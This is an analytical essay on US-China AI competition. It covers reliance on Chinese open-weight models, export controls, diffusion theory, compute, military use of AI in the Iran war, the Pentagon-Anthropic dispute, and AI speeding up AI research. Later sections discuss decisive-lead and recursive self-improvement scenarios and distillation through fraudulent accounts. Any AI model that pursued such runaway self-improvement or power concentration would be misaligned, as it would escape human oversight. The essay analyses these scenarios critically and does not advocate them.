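| What the firm relies on | What the supplier could do tomorrow | What the firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| A copy on its own servers | Nothing to the copy | Carry on |
| A copy run by an American cloud company | Nothing to the copy, but it may have a licence dispute with the cloud company | Move to another host |
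| The developer's own online service | Cut it off, raise the price or change the answers | Find a replacement at once |
| Corrections and improvements | Withhold them | Adapt its own copy |
| The next model | Charge for it or keep it closed | Keep the old one or switch |

A supplier has almost no leverage over a copy of its model that a firm has already downloaded. If Alibaba stopped all cooperation tomorrow, Airbnb's customer service would work as before. DoorDash could take its six months to switch models and serve customers with the old one in the meantime. A firm that uses a developer's online service would not have that time.

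China is weakest in chatbot services, where a supplier has the most leverage over users. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American services received 93% of all visits to chatbot websites in August 2025. In December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits, compared with 451 million for DeepSeek. Many of the world's programmers have adopted Chinese models, but the developers have less leverage over them because they cannot withdraw a model once it has been downloaded.

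The committees' comparison with Huawei also has a weakness, because carriers had to remove working Huawei equipment after their own government decided it was dangerous. A similar decision is probably the most likely reason an American firm would have to replace a Chinese model in a hurry. Such dependence does little harm alone, but it makes any other fault harder to correct. If somebody discovered a serious hidden flaw in Qwen, every firm with a deeply embedded copy would have months of work to do, and some wouldn't know they were using it. Customers of the coding tool Cursor didn't learn that its flagship model was built on one of Moonshot's until an independent developer worked it out.

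Future models give suppliers more leverage. The House committees believe that Chinese developers are selling at a loss with state support and have begun to tighten their terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, for instance, requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot first. How much Moonshot can demand depends on the alternatives. In the latest independent ranking that the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, with six Chinese models ahead of it. China's lead in open-weight models is therefore the gap that matters for dependence, because the American lead in closed models is little help to a firm that needs to run its own model.

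Luong's argument about defaults is harder to test. A country whose models everybody builds on may gain influence without threatening to withdraw anything. But Luong's own history of Chinese software gives some reason to doubt this. In the early 2000s the Chinese government paid for a version of Linux, the open operating system, to replace Microsoft Windows, because it wanted to rely less on American suppliers. It evidently thought open software gave foreigners less power over it. Private use also contributes very little to the first of Luong's loops, since Alibaba gets nothing back from Airbnb's customised Qwen unless Airbnb chooses to publish it.

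### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which shows the kind of leverage Beijing could use. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through programming interfaces (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). It exempts technology that developers have already made public. It would ban some exports, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026), and require permission for others. Officials describe the revision as routine and say it isn't aimed at any country (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026). Exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day of the announcement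 (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026).

The draft would not affect existing copies, but it would give Beijing more say over future ones. Foreigners could still use Chinese online services, which a supplier can cut off. If Chinese developers responded by offering their best models only as services, their foreign customers would become more dependent on them. There is no evidence that this is the draft's purpose, and it would give open releases simpler licensing. Keeping models at home would also hurt Beijing, because developers abroad couldn't build on them and Luong's first loop would slow down.

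American restrictions also have costs. In *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the House Select Committee on China acknowledges that firms may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheap and easy to customise. Chinese analysts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, call the DoorDash inquiry political and predict higher prices for American companies and consumers. The analysts have an obvious interest, but they are probably right about prices as long as no American open-weight model is as good for the money.

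The committees would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but they don't propose a general ban. They would also fund an American open-weight alternative, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Restricting where Chinese models are used suits the invoice example, in which the damage depends mostly on access, better than it suits a chatbot that rebooks holidays. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would have helped Cursor's customers, and it would be just as useful if the flawed model were American.

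## From better models to economic and military strength

Airbnb's choice of Qwen mostly affects Airbnb and its guests. A larger claim is that an AI lead makes a whole country richer or stronger in war. That can happen only if many thousands of firms and military units use AI well enough to get more done, and a country with slightly worse models might be better at this. Some scholars think diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, matters more than invention.

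### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the fullest case for this view in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Ding and Dafoe (2021) explain in *Engines of Power* that such technologies keep improving for a long time, find uses almost everywhere, and bring their full benefits only when people adapt other things to them. A factory owner who replaced his steam engine with one large electric motor gained very little. The big gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor, which meant rebuilding the factory. American electrification didn't take off until the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb.

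Ding argues that countries have overtaken their rivals through diffusion, the spread of new technology across the economy, whereas many earlier scholars credited dominance of the newest industries. Britain led the first industrial revolution because it had many mechanics and engineers who carried machinery from one trade to another. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the star chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through much of its industry and overtook Britain. The most telling case is Japan, which led in consumer electronics in the 1980s. Anyone who looked only at the newest industries would have expected Japan to win, but American firms put computers to wider use and had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

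Ding attributes the winners' success to training many ordinary engineers, first through night lectures for mechanics and later through computer science degrees. He concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, and that the US government worries too much about American inventions leaking.

In a roundtable on the book, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the reviewers accept much of the history but doubt how far it helps with the present. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will become general-purpose, and that the effects take longer than any politician can wait. Ding answers that researchers can make a fair guess from how many different kinds of patent mention a technology. He adds that the theory at least helps governments avoid some mistakes, such as turning away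 Chinese students who would have become engineers in America.

David Kang, another of the reviewers, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up, partly because it had too few people but more because it grew complacent and put off economic reforms. China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to have an equally large economy. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China still has further to go than Japan had. When Japan's total output peaked at 71% of America's, its output per person was about 85% of America's. China's total output is now around 65% of America's, but its output per person is only about 16% (65 ÷ 4). China therefore has far more room to grow, and Kang's argument seems stronger on this point.

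Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion because it replaces workers, which could matter more than either point above. Ding's mechanism depends on trained people who can adapt a technology to each workplace. If AI can do much of that work itself, a shortage of engineers will hold a country back less than it did with electricity.

The theory is also limited in scope. Ding (2023) told the Senate intelligence committee that his argument is about economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. For example, it does not address the concern that a model could break into power stations.

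### AI as a normal technology, and the reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion by looking at how people adopt AI. In their 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", they accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did. But they argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that deployment is slow for reasons a better model can't remove.

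Narayanan's slides on the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path into four stages. A developer trains a model, such as a language model; somebody turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor; people learn to use the product; and organisations and laws change to make the most of it. Benchmarks test only the first stage, and the last can take decades. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

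Unreliability is one obstacle to turning a model into a useful product. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Kapoor, Narayanan et al., Berkman Klein Center, 2026) proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose an agent handles 95% of a firm's invoices correctly. If it always fails on the same kind of invoice, the firm can give those to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest. If the failures are unpredictable, the clerk has to check every invoice, and the firm saves much less even though the agent's accuracy is the same.

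Narayanan and Kapoor's view should be tested against how fast people put AI to work. They don't predict that models will stop improving, and they were puzzled when readers disappointed by GPT-5 started agreeing with them, since a weak release doesn't support their view any more than a breakthrough would refute it.

The best-known critics are the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals took years to buy tools for predicting sepsis, and one of those tools missed two thirds of cases. Meanwhile, 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. In other surveys, AI use among legal professionals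 rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. People can instruct a chatbot in plain language, much as they would a junior colleague, so employers don't have to redesign the workplace first.

These figures show that people can adopt AI much faster than they adopted electric motors, but they are weaker evidence about output. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan may catch a mistake, but the hospital still has the same number of beds and operating theatres. The critics also reply that widespread use is unnecessary if AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt quickly. For the companies, this argument depends on AI speeding up AI research. The events of 2026 offer a test of it for armed forces.

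Another critic, oliviahelens, points out in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual early effects don't prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Electricity, for example, had a slow start followed by rapid change. Both sides should expect a slow start, so seeing one can't settle which of them is right about the 2030s.

### How much AI work a country can run

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, an April 2025 article, Lennart Heim gave a different reason for caring less about the gap between models. Heim, who led research on computing power at RAND, expected Chinese models to catch up that year but thought this would matter little, because the United States had far more AI chips, and chips determine how much work the models can do.

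Heim compared computing power to factories. A company with one production line can build excellent cars, but not enough to supply the market. Similarly, a developer needs only a small part of a country's chips to train one leading model. The rest run models for customers and test new ideas. Heim also compared AI systems to remote employees. A country with ten times the computing power can employ ten times as many.

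Chinese models did not catch up on schedule, since CAISI still put them about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. The delay doesn't affect the argument about what would follow if they caught up. The figure of ten is less secure. RAND's republished version of the article, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), includes a chart that gives the United States 77% of total computing capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1.

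Suppose a large country's AI can attempt 10 million tasks a day and a small country's can attempt 1 million, using Heim's tenfold figure and equally good models. Then suppose the small country switches to a weaker model that needs a fifth of the computing power per task. All the numbers are invented, and each country uses its whole capacity on one kind of task at a time.

| | Large country | Small country, equal model | Small country, weaker but cheaper model |
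|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 10 million | 1 million | 5 million |
| Success rate on routine tasks | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Routine tasks completed | 9.5 million | 0.95 million | 4.5 million |
| Success rate on hard tasks | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Hard tasks completed | 5 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |

With equal models, the large country completes ten times as much of everything. If the small country uses the weaker but more efficient model, the gap falls to about two to one on routine work, such as sorting customers' emails. On hard tasks the gap stays at ten to one, and somebody in the small country also has to find half a million good answers among 5 million attempts. Efficiency can therefore make up for a shortage of chips only on work that the weaker model does nearly as well as the stronger one.

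Ten times as much work is also unlikely to mean ten times as much wealth, because a country short of computing power will use what it has on the most valuable tasks. If the first million tasks a day are worth $50 each and the rest $10, the large country earns $140 million a day from its 10 million tasks, 2.8 times the $50 million the small one earns from its million. And if the large country's firms have only 2 million tasks ready to hand over to AI, they will have no use for the rest of its chips. Heim himself wrote that America's advantage would count only if Americans deployed AI at scale.

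More recent figures suggest an American advantage of similar size. JPMorganChase's ratio of American to Chinese data-centre capacity is 1.7 to 1, but it rises to more than 8 to 1 if every American centre is busy and 80% of the Chinese centres are idle, the highest estimate the bank cited. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors, planned to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year.

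China is also making more of its own chips. According to Chan, Huawei expected to produce 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026 and its competitor Cambricon 500,000. Heim had estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of an older Huawei chip. At that rate, the 1.25 million chips would equal roughly 400,000 B200s, enough to fill a few very large American data centres. This estimate is rough because the newer chips differ from the older one.

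Part of China's chip shortage is now Beijing's choice. Washington has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. But after the Beijing summit of May 2026, the national security publication The Cipher Brief reported that Nvidia had delivered none because the Chinese government was steering buyers towards domestic suppliers.

Chan agrees that the United States would have a decisive advantage if computing power alone determined the outcome. But he thinks China is competing on cheaper models, wider adoption, and AI in factories and robots. The Chinese company Unitree said it had made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Heim's remote employees can write software or plan deliveries, but they can't weld a ship. In manufacturing, a country may run short of suitable machines before it runs short of chips.

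### What firms have gained so far

An economy's gain from AI depends on how much AI improves each hour of work and how many hours people work with it. Controlled studies measure only the improvement per hour.

*Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced agents improved the most.

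METR found the reverse in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers, who brought 246 tasks from software they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and those tasks took them 19% longer. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time they save.

A follow-up that METR reported in February 2026 suggests a speedup instead. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, although both results are also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI probably helped most with those tasks. The tools in the follow-up were about a year old by December 2026.

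Workers used AI for few hours when economists first measured its use. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by AI Futures Project, cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Assuming that AI makes an hour of work a quarter more productive, the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

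The same multiplication shows why diffusion matters so much:

| | Share of hours with AI | Gain in those hours | Gain to the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Model twice as helpful | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Ten times as much use | 20% | 25% | 5% |

In this example, a country would gain more by spreading its present models widely than by doubling their usefulness to the few people who already use them. But a model that is twice as useful will also attract more users, and a very capable one might do whole jobs that nobody would have given to its predecessor. This is the best reason to think a lead in models could eventually become a lead in output.

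By late 2026, a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60%. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

The reported share of companies that profit from AI is higher than the share that use it, probably because the Census Bureau surveys businesses of every size, most of them small, while McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large companies. Companies also count equally towards the 37% whether the effect they report is tiny or huge, so the total benefit could have grown while the share stayed the same.

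Even so, models improved enormously over this period, and evidently few additional companies could see a difference in their profits as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this. Ding would add that American factories also gained little from electricity at first, so it would be a mistake to assume the line will stay flat.

It is also unclear whether the United States is spreading AI faster than other countries, as Ding expected. The Cipher Brief notes that Stanford's 2026 AI Index ranked the United States 24th in the world for adoption at 28%, far behind Singapore at 61% and the United Arab Emirates at 54%. But small, rich countries often adopt new technology quickly, and neither of these is a rival for world power. To learn whether America's lead in models is becoming an economic lead over China, an analyst would need the same figures for Chinese firms, including hours of use and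 the effect on output.

### Why armed forces adopt slowly

The Cipher Brief applies the argument about diffusion to war, calling an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to better data.

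The history of electricity supports this view. Ding and Dafoe found that the US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to build it fully into its operations. Senior officers disliked it because it let people on land give orders to captains at sea. Aircraft first carried radios during the First World War, but Germany didn't have them in its whole air force until 1938.

Some countries were much slower than others to adopt electrical communications, and that could be disastrous. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Russians lacked people who could encrypt radio messages, so the Germans learned their marching orders and captured about 100,000 men. Yet Russia's submarines were close to British standards, and it had pioneered the jamming of enemy radio ten years earlier. Ding and Dafoe think Russia did better with submarines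 because a few specialists could master them, whereas electrical communications needed skilled people throughout the army, and Russia's electrical industry was too small to supply them. They acknowledge that one case can't prove a general rule. But it does suggest that adopting a technology several years before an enemy can decide a battle, even if inventing it several months earlier can't.

Many military AI systems work only with a connection to distant servers, which an enemy will try to cut. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so the military can't build them into weapons or equipment that troops carry. In March 2026, the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works without a good connection, but the project is still at an early stage. Soldiers whose radios are jammed can use only models that run on nearby hardware, such as a small computer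 in a vehicle. A lead among the largest models may be a poor guide to which side has the better small ones.

### Maven in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, looks like a counterexample. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, so a recent commercial model was apparently already in use in a major war.

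The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, six years before Anthropic released its first Claude model, originally to have computers search drone video. The slow work was connecting data sources, training officers and deciding who could approve what. Once a system like this exists, its operators can presumably replace the model inside it much faster. The claim that armed forces need years is therefore right about building such systems, but probably not about upgrading them. If so, a few months' lead in models is worth more to a military that already has such a system.

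The war with Iran still doesn't show how much a lead over China would help, because Iran had no comparable AI and an American model eight months older might have done just as well. The number of targets also measures activity rather than success. To know what Maven added, analysts would have to estimate how many useful targets the same officers would have struck in the same time without it.

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). TNW's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes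 the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. By November 26 the Pentagon had not published its findings.

These accounts could all be true. Software can work as intended and still show an outdated record of a building, and an officer can then approve the target because the screen looks authoritative and hundreds more targets are waiting. The time available for each decision would be one clue. If 50 officers had shared 1,000 targets over 24 hours, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Ten officers would have had about 14 minutes per target. They may also have checked many targets before the war began. Without records of who checked what, and how old the imagery was, outsiders can't tell how much the AI was to blame.

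In the case of the strike, a more capable model might have detected that a record was out of date if it had newer information to compare it with. With only the old record, it would still have produced the wrong answer, but faster.

### Benchmarks for defence

In a foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), Philip Reiner and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, write that the Pentagon learned early on that algorithms fail "exactly where the data is dirtiest", where testing is weak and when the stakes are highest. The more than 100 national security practitioners surveyed for the paper agreed that the American government doesn't have enough independent capacity to test AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, supported the survey, but this finding is hardly partisan.

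Few existing benchmarks test how well language models perform military tasks. In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies counted 8,208 benchmarking studies of language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022. Only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those were about cyberattacks or biological weapons. Almost nobody was testing whether a model can plan supplies for a division or tell when an enemy is deceiving it.

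Jensen and Atalan also explain why a good score on other benchmarks may not carry over to military planning. A programming benchmark has well-defined tasks, and each software repair can be tested and even priced. An officer planning an operation has incomplete reports, some planted by the enemy, and there may be no agreed right answer even afterwards. They suggest judging a model as one would a junior staff officer, by whether it understands what the commander wants and copes with ambiguity.

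Their main proposal is to run uplift studies on military tasks, like the biology trials with novices. The tests would take place in war games with poor communications and active opponents, and evaluators would measure errors and compliance with the laws of war as well as speed. Measuring speed alone would be misleading if, for example, one target in ten had an out-of-date file.

| | Without AI | With AI |
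|---|---|---|
| Targets a team approves in a day | 20 | 100 |
| Out-of-date files among them | 2 | 10 |
| Share of those the team notices | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong targets that get through | 0.2 | 4 |

For simplicity, we assume the team replaces each bad file it notices with a sound target. With AI, the team lets through 20 times as many wrong targets, because it handles more files and checks each one less carefully. A general who saw only the first row would miss this and think AI had made the team five times as good. A benchmark of the model alone could not reveal the problem, because it comes from how people work with the model.

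CSIS would like to run such a programme itself, so it isn't a neutral judge of the need for one. Jensen and Atalan also don't discuss the drawbacks of making military benchmarks public. An adversary could study them to learn where American systems fail, and developers could train on them, so the most realistic tests would probably have to stay secret. The basic idea is still sound, because comparing American and Chinese models on mathematics and programming provides only very indirect evidence about war.

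### When the government can't use the leading model

The American government isn't guaranteed the use of whatever American companies build, although statements about America's lead usually assume it is. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an example. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it had a Pentagon contract worth $200 million. It wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and talks broke down.

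The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government had previously reserved this power for foreign adversaries and had never applied it to an American company, according to The Cipher Brief. Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to TNW's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

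An elected government can reasonably object to a private company deciding which lawful military operations its software may support, but a company can also reasonably refuse to sell a product for uses it considers dangerous. Treating a company as a foreign threat for refusing may discourage others from working with the government at all. Leah Siskind, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, called treating American AI companies as security risks "a strategic gift to Beijing".

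The dispute changes how one should count a military lead. If the best American model is L months ahead of the best Chinese one, the lead between the models that the two armed forces actually use is

M = L − a + c,

where a is how many months the American military's model trails the best American one, and c is the same delay for China's military. Suppose L is eight months. If the Pentagon can't use the leading company's model, the next best is three months behind, and approval takes six months, then a is nine. If China's military takes a year to adopt a model, the United States is still 11 months ahead. If China's military takes only two months, the American lead is one month.

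Nobody outside the two governments knows c. The Cipher Brief overstates the contrast between them when it says that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States must pass a law first. An order to cooperate doesn't connect a model to a command system or teach officers to use it. But it is plausible that a Chinese company would find it harder than Anthropic did to refuse.

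The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Congressional committees have similar fears about Chinese suppliers. In both cases the customer depends on a company that could change or withdraw what it provides, and the Pentagon faced this problem even with an American supplier. It could avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but American companies are behind in open-weight models.

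## Whether a short lead can become a lasting advantage

Firms and armed forces usually need years to absorb a new technology, so a lead of a few months in AI models tends to end before it has had much effect. Some writers expect AI to become an exception. If AI takes over the work of improving AI, a company slightly ahead could widen its lead, and its government might gain power that no other country could later match.

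### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The lead is shorter in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A fictional American company uses AI to speed up its research so much that a few months' head start over its Chinese rival becomes a large difference in ability.

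In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. He thought the "critical period" for building what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would probably fall within those years. If so, catching up in chips afterwards would be too late.

The full argument needs five premises:

1. AI does enough of the research to make AI progress much faster.
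2. The leader gains more from this than its followers do, so its margin in ability grows.
3. Followers can't close the margin by copying.
4. The leader can turn the margin into weapons, cyber power or wealth before it disappears.
5. Rivals can't stop the leader in time or undo the result later.

Many people value a lead without claiming that it will become a lasting advantage. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Freeman Spogli Institute that having superior hacking abilities for six to nine months "really matters" for national security. That can be true even if the advantage then disappears.

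### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best public figures come from OpenAI's study of how its own researchers use AI agents. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

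Some of this improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the period. The agents are also much better at some tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the study sampled, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

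An agent's success rate doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If agents could do half of all research work instantly, the other half would still take as long as before, so research would go only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90% of the work instantly. In its September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI likewise argued that the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck, and that computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles disappear. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents did at that time.

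METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, tried to measure the speedup itself. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

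METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration within a year. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without needing people, less than a year away.

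This is good evidence that the first premise is already partly true. But the strongest version of the argument requires much more than a doubling, which fits 16 months of progress at the old pace into eight months. METR's earlier pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, refers to economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

### What happens to a constant lag

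Faster progress makes a lead more valuable even if its length in months stays the same. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss illustrates this. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published the record in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

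If a follower stayed exactly eight months behind, its loss would be about 0.015 higher than the leader's on the old trend and 0.104 higher on the new one. On the new trend, the leader's model would typically give the correct next token 11% more probability than the follower's would, compared with 1.5% more on the old trend.

But ability did not necessarily improve seven times as fast. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a December 5 note in which METR tries to explain why two capability indices show no such break in their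 trends. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

The cause of the break is also disputed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That is plausible, since *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If gw is right, the steep fall is a one-time recovery and is little evidence about whether AI is speeding up research. The record isn't enough to settle this, and OpenAI says the set of text it used for the measurement is small.

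METR's rough doubling is a safer basis for calculations about ability. In CAISI's scores, GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which corresponds to a lag of about eight months. If the American frontier rose twice as fast and the lag stayed at eight months, the lead would grow to 920 points.

| | Old pace | Twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 8 months | 8 months |
| Lead in points | 460 | 920 |
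| Ratio of the odds of success | 12.5 | 156 |
| Leader's success on tasks the follower solves 1% of the time | 11% | 61% |
| Leader's success on tasks the follower solves 50% of the time | 93% | 99.4% |

If the pace of progress doubles while the lag stays at eight months, the ratio of the leader's odds of success to the follower's is squared. On the hardest tasks, the leader goes from succeeding occasionally to succeeding more often than not, a difference a government might well notice in a cyber campaign. An analyst who reports only the lag would miss this change.

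But a larger gap may not last. If the leader's pace doubles once, the follower reaches the same point eight months later and speeds up too. The gap grows from 460 to 920 points during those eight months, then stays constant. If the leader's progress later stalls, the follower catches up eight months after that. The gap keeps growing only if progress keeps accelerating or the follower falls further behind in time.

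So far there is little sign of followers falling further behind. CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months in May 2026 to six in July, and an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview's hacking skills in less than five months. METR saw Anthropic speed up during roughly the same months. A follower can keep a constant lag behind an accelerating leader only by accelerating too, so Chinese developers must have sped up, whether through their own AI-assisted research or by copying. The delays to Chinese releases in late 2026 may still lengthen the lag. The comparisons also leave out models that American companies use only internally, so if the best research models are among them, the real gap is larger than outsiders can measure.

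### Distillation, published research and theft

The best-known way to catch up is distillation, in which a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers. It doesn't require access to the stronger model's parameters, and export controls on chips don't prevent it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of sending Claude millions of requests through thousands of fraudulent accounts (Elbaum, 2026, *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*).

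Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, illustrates the savings with a 2023 Stanford experiment that produced a capable imitation for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The example overstates the savings, because the Stanford team started from Llama and trained it on answers from an OpenAI model. The $600 covered teaching Llama to follow instructions but not the cost of training Llama itself.

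Nobody has measured how much of China's catch-up is due to distillation. Chhabra estimates that the American lead would be about 18 months without it, instead of six to nine, which implies that distillation has shortened the lead by nine to 12 months. Sasha Baker, his counterpart at OpenAI, called it "a leg up" in the same discussion but thought China's researchers would have very capable models anyway. Elbaum considers a large effect highly likely, but he infers this mainly from his view that Chinese companies have too little computing power to have discovered everything themselves. More efficient training methods would also explain their progress. The strongest evidence that distillation matters is the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 after American companies made distillation harder, but a new chip rule that took effect at almost the same time could also have caused the delay.

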